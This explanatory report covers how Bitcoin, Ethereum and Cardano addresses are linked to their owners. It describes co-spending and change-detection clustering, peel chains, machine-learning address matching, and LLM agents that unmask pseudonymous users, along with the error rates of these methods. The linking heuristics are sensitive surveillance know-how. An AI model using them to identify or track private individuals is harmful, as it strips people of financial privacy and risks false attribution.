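# AI-Enabled Deanonymization of Pseudonymous Financial and On-Chain Activity

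## How financial pseudonyms work and what unmasking one requires

A financial pseudonym is a label that stands in for a person's name in a record of payments. On a public blockchain, the shared database that records transactions in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, the label is an address, a string of characters used to send or receive funds. A bank that releases card data for research can create pseudonyms by replacing each customer's name with a code. In both cases, the record shows the payments but not the names. Deanonymization means identifying the real person behind a pseudonymous record. Linkage requires only showing that two records belong to the same person, whoever that is.

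### What a public ledger shows

Bitcoin publishes its transactions because it has no bank or other central authority to check that people don't spend the same coin twice. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the system, Nakamoto solved this problem by having every payment announced to everyone. Bitcoin therefore can't protect privacy as banks do, by letting only the bank and the parties see the records. Instead, Nakamoto proposed publishing the payments but withholding the owners' identities, much as a stock exchange publishes the time and size of each trade without naming the traders.

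Anyone can therefore look up how much moved, when, and between which addresses. The law firm Jones Day, in *No Search Warrant Required for Records of Bitcoin Transactions* (2020), compares addresses to bank-account numbers. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a bank checks who a customer is before it opens an account. A cryptocurrency user's software picks a large random number, the private key that authorises payments, and computes an address from it. Addresses are free and nobody registers them, so one person can have thousands.

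This makes the system pseudonymous, which is weaker than anonymous. The University of Edinburgh lecture *Anonymity and privacy, network security, wallets* explains that every action in a pseudonymous system carries a tag, like a Reddit username, while an action in an anonymous system could have come from any member of a crowd, like a ballot in a general election. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) points out that once somebody links an address to a name, everything that address has ever done is linked to the name too, and the owner cannot delete any of it. Early protocol designers often assumed that addresses provided strong anonymity. According to the survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), quantitative research has since refuted that assumption.

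### Bitcoin's change and Ethereum's balances

The two largest public blockchains keep their books differently, and the difference decides which clues an investigator gets.

Bitcoin records funds as unspent outputs rather than account balances. An unspent output is an amount that an earlier transaction paid to an address and that nobody has spent yet. The owner's wallet (the software or keys that control the addresses) adds up these outputs to show a balance. An output cannot be partly spent, so if someone who received 5 coins in one output wants to pay 2, the wallet spends all 5 and creates two new outputs: 2 for the payee and slightly under 3 back to the payer as change. The remainder is the transaction fee. The change often goes to a new address, and an outsider sees both outputs but no label showing which is the payment. If the payer holds only small outputs, the wallet has to combine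 several of them as inputs to one transaction.

Nakamoto advised using new keys for every transaction so that outsiders could not connect the transactions, but conceded that a transaction with several inputs reveals that one owner held them all. Most Bitcoin analysis developed from this observation.

Ethereum works more like a bank. Its official documentation, *Ethereum accounts*, describes an account as an entity with a running balance and a counter of the transactions it has sent. A payment of 2 from a balance of 5 leaves 3, less the fee, at the same address. An ordinary payment has one sender and produces no change to follow, so the clue that Nakamoto worried about does not appear. But because the balance stays put, people tend to keep using the same address, and their trades, loans and holdings of tokens (the other assets that circulate on Ethereum) accumulate there. A Bitcoin investigator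 typically has to gather one person's scattered addresses before there is much history to read, while an Ethereum investigator may have years of history from the start but no obvious way to find the same person's second account.

### From an address to a person

Most criminal investigations start from a suspect address and follow the money until it reaches an exit point, usually an exchange, where the owner can turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019) describes the two techniques that investigators rely on most to do this.

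The first is clustering, which sorts addresses into sets that probably have one owner each. Anyone can do it, because the ledger and some of the analysis tools are free to download. But the sets are inferred from how people usually behave, and they don't show who the owners are. *Time Tells All* (2025), a paper about deanonymizing users through their internet connections, states that attacks that only cluster addresses cannot reveal a real-world identity. Much of the research presented as deanonymization does only this clustering.

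The second is the attribution tag, a label stating who controls an address. A tag on one address extends to the rest of its cluster, so a single good tag can identify a very large number of addresses. Services such as exchanges and gambling sites are the natural targets. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) explains that many of them reuse addresses and so form enormous clusters, and that identifying a service identifies one side of every payment into or out of it. Some tags are easy to obtain, as when a charity posts its donation address on its website. Others come from sources that are not public, and these are presumably much of what tracing firms such as Chainalysis and Elliptic sell. Tags vary a lot in quality. Fröwis and colleagues give the example of an address tagged "ransomware", which might belong to the criminal or to a victim.

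At this point the investigator knows that an unnamed person sent money to a particular exchange. Naming that person requires information that the ledger does not hold. The most dependable source is the exchange's KYC ("know your customer") records, the identity records that the law requires exchanges and banks to collect. The IRS, the US tax authority, asked the exchange Coinbase for complete user profiles, its due diligence on customers, transaction logs, account statements and correspondence, according to *Harper v. Werfel*, a 2024 ruling by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. The IRS obtained three years of transaction records on more than 14,000 customers, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to take up the case. The IRS had no warrant, and the appeals court held that it did not need one. The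 court reasoned that these were business records and that customers had handed over the information voluntarily, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (2024).

In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided an earlier case that shows each step of an unmasking. Federal agents hired an outside service to analyse the Bitcoin ledger, and it found the cluster of addresses belonging to an illegal website. This identified the website but not the people paying it, so the agents served a grand jury subpoena on Coinbase for information on every customer who had sent money to that cluster. Coinbase supplied names from its files, and the agents got a search warrant for one customer's home.

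People without subpoena power can connect an address to a name in two other ways. They can use a leak or an official disclosure, such as the filings in the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, which listed customers' transactions beside their names. They can also use what the owner has written in public, such as an address in a forum signature, a boast about a purchase, or a remark about which tokens they hold. Smirnov and colleagues call these facts off-chain cues. Police start with an address and look for its owner, but the attacker they describe starts with a known name or social media profile and looks for the address. Anyone with patience can use these sources, and most of them are text, so this is probably where a language model would help most.

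### Measuring how much a clue gives away

Imagine a list of 1,000 addresses, one of which belongs to a certain forum user. Those 1,000 are the anonymity set, the candidates who still fit the evidence. Researchers measure its size in bits, where each bit halves the set. Ten halvings would bring 1,024 candidates down to one, so singling out an address here takes about 10 bits. Now the user mentions borrowing from a particular lending service last Tuesday, and 8 of the 1,000 addresses did that. With *N* candidates before the clue and *k* after it, the information gain is

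$$\log_2\left(\frac{N}{k}\right) = \log_2\left(\frac{1000}{8}\right) \approx 7 \text{ bits.}$$

Three bits of doubt remain, and three more clues that each halve the set would remove them.

That last step assumes the clues are independent. If the user also mentions owning the lending service's token, and all 8 remaining addresses hold it, the second clue adds nothing. Smirnov and colleagues check for this by comparing what two clues yield together with the sum of what each yields alone. An anonymity set of one identifies the user only if the clues are true and the user's address was on the original list. If the user actually borrowed on Monday but misremembered the day, the same calculation may single out a stranger's address.

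Bits describe the search for one person. To judge a method over many attempts, researchers use precision, the share of identifications that are correct, and recall, the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified. Suppose 100 of the same 1,000 addresses belong to people on a list of names. An investigator names owners for only 50 of the 1,000 addresses and gets 40 right. Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Neither number means much without the other, because a more cautious investigator would probably name fewer people and be right more often.

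Precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. Say the 10 wrong names all fell on the 900 addresses whose owners were not on the list. Run the same method on 10,000 addresses, still with only 100 findable owners, and it should produce the same 40 correct names and about 110 wrong ones. Recall has not moved and precision is down to 27%. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, write the relation as

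$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + \pi m + (1-\pi) f}$$

where *π* is the share of targets who have a match, *R* is recall, *m* is the share of matchable targets who get a wrong name, and *f* is the share of unmatchable ones who get any name at all. (The letters for the three rates are simplified here.) When *π* is small, even a tiny *f* swamps the correct answers. A method that looks excellent on a test set in which everyone has a match can do much worse on the open internet.

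### What a language model might add

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate more text. Through this training, it also learns to summarise, compare documents, answer questions and write code. An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as web search and code. It runs a search, uses the results to choose what to search for next, and repeats this until it finds an answer or stops without one. Lermen and colleagues gave their agent a description of a person, drawn from pseudonymous posts, and had it try to identify the person by searching the web and checking sources against each other.

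People make three different claims about how AI changes deanonymization, often together. The first is that AI can unmask people whom no human investigator could. The second is that AI does what a skilled investigator would do, for much less money and time. The third is that someone with no training can now do it. Lermen and colleagues come close to making all three. Their introduction attributes the change to cost, since a skilled investigator would recognise the signals their models exploit. Their conclusion mentions attacks that "would not have previously been possible", but the comparison is with older algorithms that needed structured data, not with a human who has plenty of time. They also write that language models "democratize deanonymization", but elsewhere they describe the attacker as moderately sophisticated.

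The claims need different evidence. To support the capability claim, a study would have to compare AI with good investigators who have unlimited time. The cost claim needs a price per case at comparable accuracy. Testing the expertise claim means giving novices the task with and without AI, so a paper in which security researchers build the system themselves cannot settle it. Cost matters because most pseudonymous people have never been worth a skilled investigator's fee, so none has pursued them. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity, and a low enough price removes it.

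### What different kinds of study can establish

Studies that use only the ledger can show that addresses probably share an owner, but their error rates are hard to measure because almost nobody has a verified list of who owns which address. Studies that match the ledger against outside data can measure how much a clue shrinks the anonymity set. They usually assume the clue is true, and Smirnov and colleagues also assume that each person has only one address. Authorship tests compare writing or coding habits to pick the most likely author from a set of candidates. Their results depend heavily on how large that set is and whether it includes the real author.

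Controlled experiments with agents can measure precision and recall because the researchers know who owns each account. To have that information, researchers mostly have to use people who had already linked their accounts to their names, and then remove the link. These people were probably not trying very hard to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about ordinary users. Even if they are right, precision would still fall where fewer targets have a match, and they vary that share separately to measure the effect.

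Evidence from tracing tools in use is closer to practice but harder to check, because the vendor may keep both the method and the tags secret. Court cases and news reports can establish that someone unmasked a particular person and what happened next, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Unless the person responsible explains how they did it, there may be no way to tell whether AI was involved.

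## Grouping Bitcoin addresses by owner

Analysts sort Bitcoin addresses into clusters mainly by using two rules. The co-spending rule groups addresses that jointly fund a payment. Change detection then adds the address that received the payer's leftover coins. Either rule can produce errors that attribute one person's payments to somebody else.

### The two rules on one payment

Suppose a customer owes a shop 5 coins. Her wallet holds 3 coins at address A and 2.4 at address B, so it has to spend both. The ledger shows this transaction:

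| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| A: 3 coins | C: 5 coins |
| B: 2.4 coins | D: 0.3992 coins |

The missing 0.0008 is the fee. This transaction needed signatures from the private keys of both A and B. The simplest explanation is that one person holds both keys, so the co-spending rule puts A and B in one cluster. If B and a new address E later fund another payment together, E joins the cluster, even though A and E never appear in the same transaction. In a graph where each address is a point and a line connects each co-spent pair, a cluster is all the points that can be reached from one another along the lines.

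Co-spending doesn't settle which output is the change, but several clues point to D:

- People tend to pay round amounts, and 5 is rounder than 0.3992.
- If the payment had been 0.3992, either input could have covered it alone, and the wallet would have had no reason to spend both.
- Wallets usually create a new address for change. If C has received coins before and D has not, D looks like the change.
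- Bitcoin addresses come in several formats. If A, B and D share one and C has another, D probably came from the same wallet as A and B.
- When somebody later spends the coins at D, that transaction may have the same technical settings as this one, such as a lock time (the earliest point at which a transaction can enter the ledger). Matching settings suggest the same software.

An analyst who accepts these clues adds D to the cluster. That's valuable because D's next payment would otherwise look like a stranger's.

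### How one wrong link spreads

If the shop instead creates C for this sale, and the customer's wallet sends the change to an address it has used before, C is the only new address. An analyst relying on newness alone then labels C as the change address and treats the customer and the shop as one owner.

An analyst who wrongly links a customer's cluster of 3 addresses to a shop's cluster of 40,000 assigns a common owner to 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 pairs of addresses that don't have one. Another wrong link might join the shop to an exchange with a million addresses, adding about 40 billion false pairs. The customer, the shop and the exchange would then appear to be a single owner, an error researchers call cluster collapse.

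The errors accumulate because the standard rules only merge clusters. As of 2016, Harrigan and Fretter knew of no published rule for splitting them. The rules are also most likely to wrongly merge large services with each other, since their customers constantly trade back and forth and every trade is another chance for a mistake.

### From a million keys to named services

In *An Analysis of Anonymity in the Bitcoin System*, Reid and Harrigan (2011) applied the co-spending rule to the 1,253,054 public keys (here equivalent to addresses) in the ledger up to July 2011. The rule found 86,641 groups of two or more keys and left 795,037 keys on their own, giving 881,678 apparent users, only about 30% fewer than the number of keys. But the groups averaged about five keys each, and they had expected mostly one-time keys that nobody could connect.

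The researchers needed information from outside the ledger to identify who owned some of the groups. They collected keys from forum signatures, Twitter, and a website that gave away small amounts of bitcoin and published the recipients' IP addresses. Keys that people had posted publicly often belonged to one of the groups.

In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) linked addresses to the services that controlled them by transacting with those services. They made 344 transactions with mining pools, wallet services, exchanges, gambling sites and shops. They also kept a wallet at Silk Road, an online black market for drugs, which let them tag its addresses without buying anything. They knew their own side of each transaction, so they could attribute the other side to the service. This gave them 1,070 hand-tagged addresses.

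By then the ledger held 12,056,684 keys. Grouping them by co-spending gave at most about 6.6 million users, which the authors considered a large overestimate, partly because their tags showed that 20 of the clusters all belonged to the exchange Mt. Gox. To merge more clusters, they made the newness clue a formal rule. The rule treats an output as change if its address has never appeared before, every other output in the transaction goes to an address that has, no output returns to an input address, and the transaction isn't a mining reward.

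The first attempt labelled over 4 million change addresses. The researchers had no list of true owners to check against, so they counted a label as wrong if the address later received coins again, because a change address should be used only once. By that test, 13% of the labels were wrong. Many of these weren't real errors, because the betting site Satoshi Dice sends winnings back to the address that placed the bet. Excluding such cases lowered the rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address lowered it to 0.17%.

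They still got a cluster of 1.6 million keys that wrongly combined Mt. Gox, Silk Road, the wallet service Instawallet and the payment processor BitPay. Some wallets had used a change address twice, as in the shop example above, and others had mixed two ways of handling change. They excluded transactions with either pattern and removed a few other errors by hand. The estimated error rate of 0.17% was a poor guide to the risk of collapse, partly because a small rate is enough to cause one and partly because their check misses some kinds of mistakes. For example, if the rule mislabels a shop's address and the shop never uses that address again, the ledger contains no evidence of the mistake.

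"A Fistful of Bitcoins" used its refined clusters to extend 1,070 address tags to more than 1.8 million addresses, about 1,600 times as many. Services, rather than individuals, controlled nearly all of these addresses. The paper also distinguishes control of an address from ownership of the money in it. Instawallet controlled all the addresses it generated, but the coins belonged to its many customers, so a perfectly accurate cluster can still contain thousands of people's funds. The paper concluded that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to identify who was paying whom.

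### Why co-spending works so well

Nakamoto's advice to use new keys for every transaction should have kept clusters small. Harrigan and Fretter examined the ledger's first seven years to see why it had not. People often reused addresses, and they combined coins from different addresses when they could have avoided it, for example by making several smaller payments. The largest services had also become hubs. Excluding one collapsed cluster, 1,955 clusters had at least 1,000 addresses, and together they held 16% of all addresses but accounted for 23% of all transaction outputs.

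Clusters also grew gradually. A typical merge added a single address to a larger cluster, and two large clusters rarely joined. An investigator's results from last year therefore mostly still hold this year, and a sudden merger of two large clusters is suspicious in itself.

The excluded cluster, which had merged different owners' addresses, began as Mt. Gox's and grew to over 10 million addresses. For a time, the exchange let customers import private keys from their own wallets. When it spent a customer's imported coins together with its own, the co-spending rule added the customer's earlier addresses to the exchange's cluster. Of the 0.01% of transactions that caused the biggest jumps in cluster size while Mt. Gox operated, most spent coins from this cluster.

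Harrigan and Fretter describe an early test against real wallets, in a 2015 master's thesis by Jonas Nick. He exploited a flaw that caused lightweight wallet programs to leak which addresses they held. Co-spending could identify more than 69% of the addresses in those wallets. That is impressive for such a simple rule, but the figure doesn't measure how often the rule wrongly added other people's addresses.

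### Training a model to find change

Change detection was hard to improve because nobody had a large set of transactions in which the change address was known. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, Möser and Narayanan (2021) realised that later transactions often reveal which address received the change. Suppose the customer in the shop example receives more coins at A and then spends them together with the coins at D. Co-spending now puts A and D in the same cluster, so D must have received the change from the earlier payment.

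They searched the ledger up to June 2021 for two-output transactions where this had happened, and found 53.41 million candidates. The largest group they discarded was 15.17 million transactions in which co-spending had already revealed the change when the payment was made, so there was nothing to predict. They also removed transactions in which both outputs seemed to belong to the payer, and transactions from clusters that had probably already collapsed. This left 35.26 million transactions from 3.6 million clusters.

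With these they could finally measure the individual clues. They tested 26 variants, and a selection shows how uneven they are:

| Clue | Change outputs found | Payments mistaken for change |
|---|---|---|
| Round payment amount (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% |
| Next transaction has matching lock-time behaviour | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| One input would have been enough | 30.6% | 2.6% |
| Next transaction has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% |
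| Change has the same address format as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% |

No single clue identifies even half of the change outputs. The clues can be combined by a vote that accepts an output only if it wins by a wide margin, but a vote counts weak and strong clues equally. Möser and Narayanan therefore trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of tests on their features. The model used the result of every clue along with facts about the transaction, such as its value, fee, number of inputs and date. Including the date lets the model give a clue more weight in the years when it worked.

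The random forest was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, with all the transactions from any one cluster kept on the same side of the split. At a setting where only 0.06% of payments were mistaken for change, the vote found about 39% of the change outputs and the random forest found 82%.

The model also did well on two sets of transactions from outside this data. It ranked a randomly chosen change output above a randomly chosen payment output with probability 0.996 on 11,196 ransomware payments that other researchers had identified, and 0.976 on 268,774 transactions between known services.

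The results for predicting change are strong, but they depend on the co-spending heuristic being right, because the known answers were derived from it. The method also selects for people who reuse addresses. Of the transactions whose change was known, 38.9% had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6% of those whose change was still unknown. People careful enough never to combine or reuse addresses would barely appear in the data, though they are presumably the people investigators most want to find.

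#### Limiting the collapse

Möser and Narayanan then applied the model to about 310 million transactions whose change output was unknown. They accepted an output as change only if the model gave it a probability above 0.99, which corresponded to a false positive rate of 0.044%. If that rate held across some 300 million transactions, it would produce about 130,000 wrong links.

The grouping failed badly. It merged 113 of the 273 known services used as a check into a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses.

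Their solution was to use the model's confident negatives as well. Write $p_i$ for the probability that output $i$ is change. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_i > 0.99 &: \text{merge the payer's cluster with the output's cluster} \\
p_i < 0.01 &: \text{never merge these two clusters}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the shop example, if the model assigns high confidence to C having received a payment, the customer and the shop must be different owners. The program records this and blocks any later merge that would join them. Two busy exchanges make thousands of recognisable payments to each other, so even if the model gets one wrong, the others prevent the merge.

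The constraints blocked 413,608 merges. The Mt. Gox cluster grew by only 10%, and two known services merged in seven cases, whereas without the constraints 113 had ended up in one cluster. The strict threshold was still necessary, because loosening it to allow a 0.1% false positive rate produced 12 collapses among the known services, and a 1% rate produced 60.

Even so, the largest remaining cluster had 40.5 million addresses. It came from merging many small clusters, including 9.4 million that had each sent a single transaction. It may be one huge service or a slower kind of collapse. Checking the cluster against known services can't show which, because that check only reveals a mistaken merge if it joins two of them.

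Better clustering also raised the paper's estimate of the bitcoins that 15 darknet markets had sent to exchanges from 823,839 to 937,330, an increase of 13.8%.

### Following a chain of change

Change detection is more powerful when one owner makes many payments in a row from a single pile of coins. Say someone with 100 coins pays out 2 and sends the other 98 to a new address of their own. From there they pay out 3 and send 95 to another new address, and so on. Researchers call this a peel chain. An analyst who recognises the change at each step can follow the owner through dozens of addresses, even if the owner used each address only once and never combined coins from different ones.

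Co-spending can't link the addresses in a peel chain, because every transaction has a single input. Kappos and colleagues designed a rule for peel chains in 2022. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains that a peel chain represents many transactions by the same entity, so following the chain also clusters its addresses. The transactions tend to look alike, which makes the chain easier to follow. Möser and Narayanan note that they have consistent numbers of inputs and outputs.

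Errors compound as an analyst follows a chain of payments. If the analyst picks the right output 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of still following the original owner after 50 payments is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. After one wrong pick, the analyst is following the spending of someone the original owner paid.

Wang and colleagues found further links between addresses in payments that never reached the ledger. A new Bitcoin payment first waits in a queue on the network's computers, and the payer can speed it up by replacing it with a version that offers a higher fee. Both versions spend at least one of the same coins, so they come from the same owner, but only one becomes permanent. From May to December 2022, the researchers recorded the queue through computers in five countries and found 1,415,140 transactions that never became permanent. Applying co-spending to the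 queued transactions cut the number of apparent owners by 2.3%, and three new rules cut it by a further 9.8%.

Clustering papers often report progress as a reduction in the number of inferred owners. This measure needs care because wrong merges reduce the number just as correct ones do, and merging every address into a single cluster would reduce it to one.

### CoinJoin and changing wallets

Strangers can fund a Bitcoin transaction together without revealing their private keys to each other. In a CoinJoin, several people agree on one joint transaction and each signs only for their own input. Meiklejohn and colleagues considered the co-spending heuristic quite safe in 2013 because they wrongly reasoned that strangers would have to share their keys to do this.

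If three strangers put 1.3, 1.5 and 2.1 coins into one transaction, each can receive exactly 1 coin at a new address and the remainder as change. An outsider can't tell which of the three equal outputs belongs to whom. An analyst who applies the co-spending heuristic would wrongly conclude that the three strangers are one person. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) points out that this mistake also merges the clusters to which the input addresses legitimately belonged.

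CoinJoin is widely used. *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* (Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 391,000 bitcoins mixed since 2018 through services with a central coordinator. Law enforcement action led to the shutdown of the coordinators of the three leading designs in June 2024.

Analysts often try to filter out CoinJoins before clustering, and many are easy to spot because of their repeated equal amounts. PayJoin, in which the payer and the payee both contribute inputs, is harder to detect because the transaction can look like an ordinary payment. Clustering by co-spending then makes the serious error of treating a customer and the business she paid as one owner.

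The change rules are even more fragile, since they depend on habits that software developers can alter in any update. By 2013, payouts from mining pools and bets on gambling sites had made it common to pay two people in one transaction, which some early researchers had assumed users rarely did. In the same period, 23% of transactions over six months returned the change to an input address, which some popular wallets did by default.

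Möser and Narayanan found that clues such as round amounts had become less useful over the years. In late 2017, wallets began adopting SegWit, an upgrade that introduced new address formats, and both correct and incorrect votes from the technical clues increased. If a customer's wallet switches to the new format for change while the shop still uses the old one, the shop's address is the one that matches the customer's inputs, and an analyst could mistake it for the change address.

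New features can also make people easier to trace. Each optional setting is another way for wallets to differ, and the technical clues produced more correct votes as the number of settings grew. A rule that worked in 2015 may fail on a payment from 2026, but the newer payment may contain clues that didn't exist in 2015.

### Checking clusters against independent records

Möser and Narayanan came closest to checking clusters using only the ledger, but they used one grouping rule to test another. An independent test requires a list of the addresses that a real owner controls.

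Police sometimes obtain a criminal service's address records when they seize it. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared data from three seized services, the mixer BestMixer and the black markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market, with the addresses that the tracing company Chainalysis had attributed to each. Fewer than 0.5% of the attributions were false positives, but coverage ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%. An address that Chainalysis attributed to one of these services therefore very probably belonged to it, but many of the service's other addresses could be missing from the attributions. Coverage also changed over time, and a comparison with a second tracing company showed that the results were hard to generalise.

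This result is reassuring about false accusations, an issue that has since come up in criminal trials. But the test was of a commercial product, which combines clustering with labels and other information the company has gathered, so it doesn't measure the error rate of the public rules.

The results are much worse for those. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) starts from about 100,000 addresses labelled with the names of the entities that controlled them. It samples 500 transactions that each involved at least two labelled addresses, and tests whether each method puts pairs of these addresses in the same cluster.

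The standard rules correctly joined about 73% of pairs with the same owner, but also wrongly joined about 55% of pairs with different owners. Their accuracy averaged over the two kinds of pair was 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own version of Möser and Narayanan's method scored 57.6%.

The new method starts with the clusters that the standard rules produce. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between records, converts each address's activity and surroundings into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for addresses in the same cluster and less similar for addresses in different clusters. The program then splits clusters whose parts look too dissimilar. This raised the score to 67.6% and cut the wrongly joined pairs from about 55% to about 21%, but the method found only about 56% of the true pairs. It ran on a single Apple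 computer without a graphics processor, so the expense of computing is no great barrier to this kind of analysis.

The paper also tests 500 CoinJoin transactions. Without a CoinJoin filter, the standard rules always join inputs, so they separated none of the participants. The best version of the neural network method separated 45.8% of the pairs, and adding CoinJoin examples to the training data raised this to 63.4%. Before that, the network failed to separate many pairs because addresses in a CoinJoin are close together on the ledger, which is usually a sign of common ownership.

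Lubbertsen and colleagues found under 0.5% false positives when they checked addresses that a company had decided to label. Schnoering and colleagues found that the rules joined over half of the pairs they should have kept apart, but those pairs all came from transactions involving several labelled addresses, where mistakes are most likely. The two figures therefore have different denominators. A test on random pairs would make the same rules look excellent, because two addresses picked at random from the whole ledger would almost never share a cluster.

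Neither test covers ordinary people. The seized data came from criminal services, and Schnoering and colleagues left out addresses associated with individuals. The leaked wallets Nick studied in 2015 are probably still the closest to a public test on private users, but the software and habits he measured have changed a great deal since.

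## Ethereum accounts, mixers and privacy coins

The two rules for clustering Bitcoin addresses, co-spending and change detection, don't work on Ethereum because an ordinary payment there comes from a single address and leaves no change. Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) point out in *Blockchain is Watching You* that this design makes people reuse addresses. The difficult part is finding the same person's other addresses.

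### Finding the second address

Exchange deposit addresses provide the most productive clue. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address and moves whatever arrives there into its main wallet. If addresses A and B both send coins to deposit address D, they probably belong to the customer who was assigned D, even if A and B have never paid each other. This inference is wrong when someone pays a friend by sending coins directly to the friend's deposit address.

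Friedhelm Victor, who devised this rule, added two more. One links addresses that claim an airdrop, a free handout of tokens, and then collect the tokens at one of those addresses. The other links an address to a second address that it authorises to spend its tokens. Across Ethereum's first four years, the three rules clustered 17.9% of active user addresses. Béres and colleagues consider the airdrop approach powerful but note that it doesn't work on anyone who never took part in an airdrop.

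Cardano, a blockchain that tracks unspent outputs as Bitcoin does, also lets analysts link addresses through staking. Users can earn rewards by staking, which means backing one of the operators who add transactions to the ledger. Many Cardano addresses therefore refer to two keys, one that spends the coins and a stake key that collects the rewards. In *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*, Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025) grouped addresses that shared a stake key as well as addresses that funded a payment together. Grouping by shared payments alone sorted 40.3 million addresses into 19.2 million clusters, and using both rules reduced this to 8.8 million.

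Twelve of those clusters had more than 200,000 addresses each, and Chegenizadeh and colleagues think false links probably created them, as in the cluster collapses on Bitcoin. Some Cardano software lets several people sign one transaction, which breaks the co-spending rule. People can also attach someone else's stake key to their own address to add their stake to that person's pool. The researchers had no list of true owners and left removing false links to later work, so the error rate in the smaller clusters is unknown.

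### Habits as clues

People who keep two Ethereum addresses separate may still use both at the same hours and with the same services. To test how much this reveals, Béres and colleagues needed pairs of addresses known to have the same owner. They found such pairs through the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people register a readable name for an address. Of the 890 ENS names they collected from Twitter profiles, 129 led to exactly two addresses.

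The researchers described each address by the times of day it sent transactions, the fees it paid, and its connections in the transaction graph. They recorded the times as a histogram and divided each fee by that day's average so that busy days didn't distort the comparison. For the graph, a program gave each address a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for addresses that had similar connections. The researchers then took one address from each known pair, ranked the rest of a pool of 3,321 addresses by similarity to it, and checked where its partner ranked.

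The transaction graph revealed more than time of day or fees. Two graph methods combined yielded 1.6 bits of information on average, which shrinks the anonymity set by a factor of $2^{1.6} \approx 3$, from 3,321 candidates to about 1,100. Some partner addresses ranked much higher than this average implies, but habits alone were far from enough to identify a typical user. The people in the test had put their ENS names on Twitter, so they may have been less careful than someone who wants to stay hidden.

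### Models trained on transaction histories

Newer models learn from data which patterns matter. A graph neural network starts with a few facts about each address, such as the amounts it sends, and repeatedly updates them with facts about its neighbours. After two rounds, the description of an address also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A transformer, the type of model behind today's language models, can instead treat an address's transactions as a sequence, like the words in a sentence.

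*BERT4ETH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer to fill in missing addresses in Ethereum transaction histories. The model receives one address's transactions in order, with many of the other parties' addresses hidden, and has to pick out each hidden address from a set that includes wrong answers. Language models trained this way usually have about 15% of their words hidden. That would be too easy on Ethereum, where 48% of transactions go to the same receiver as the sender's previous one, so *BERT4ETH* hid 80% of the addresses.

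Popular services caused another problem, because the model can rate two strangers as similar just because both trade on Uniswap, a large exchange that runs as a program on Ethereum. The researchers therefore used popular addresses especially often as wrong answers during training, which made the model give more weight to rare ones. The training uses no names and produces a list of numbers for each address that summarises its behaviour.

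#### Spotting a scammer and finding an owner

Hu and colleagues tested these lists on two tasks. The first was to decide whether an address belonged to a phishing scam, using 3,220 known phishing addresses and a large sample of normal ones. After further training on this task, the best version reached 74% precision and 61% recall. Its F1 score, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, was 0.67.

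The other task was to find an owner's second address. The researchers took 288 pairs of addresses from ENS and, for each pair, ranked 595,373 candidates by how closely their lists matched the first address's list. The best version ranked the right address first for only 20% of the pairs, but in the top 100 for 51%. Narrowing 595,373 candidates to 100 provides about 12.5 of the 19.2 bits needed to identify one address. Every person in the test had a second address to find, but many real targets don't, and the model would still rank a wrong address first for them.

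Detecting phishing addresses and matching addresses to the same owner depend on different information. Scam addresses resemble each other: phishing addresses had 1.25 incoming transactions for every outgoing one, compared with 0.385 for normal addresses. Matching two addresses to one owner requires finding what sets that owner apart. When the researchers went back to blanking out only 15%, the F1 score for phishing (before the further training) fell from 0.50 to 0.31, while matching hardly changed. When they stopped using popular addresses as frequent wrong answers, the share of first guesses that were correct in matching fell from 16.3% to 4.5%.

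Papers sometimes blur the difference between classifying an address and identifying its owner. In *KGBERT4Eth* (2025), "account deanonymization" means sorting addresses into types such as airdrop hunters and trading bots. An exchange might reasonably freeze a payment because a model flagged the address as a likely scam, but police can't identify the owner from that flag alone.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, survey the two tasks separately and find that the best current methods for both rely heavily on the transaction graph, either directly or through sequences like BERT4ETH's. Recent work favours models that use the graph directly, but Allen and colleagues know of no test comparing BERT4ETH with the newer graph models. *LMAE4Eth* (2025) also criticises BERT4ETH's training because it hides addresses but not amounts or other financial details, so the model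 learns which accounts transact with each other but largely misses how they pay.

### Withdrawals from Tornado Cash

Someone who knows that their address is traceable can try to switch to a clean one. The best-known tool for this on Ethereum is Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of programs on the blockchain, with no operator holding the money. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

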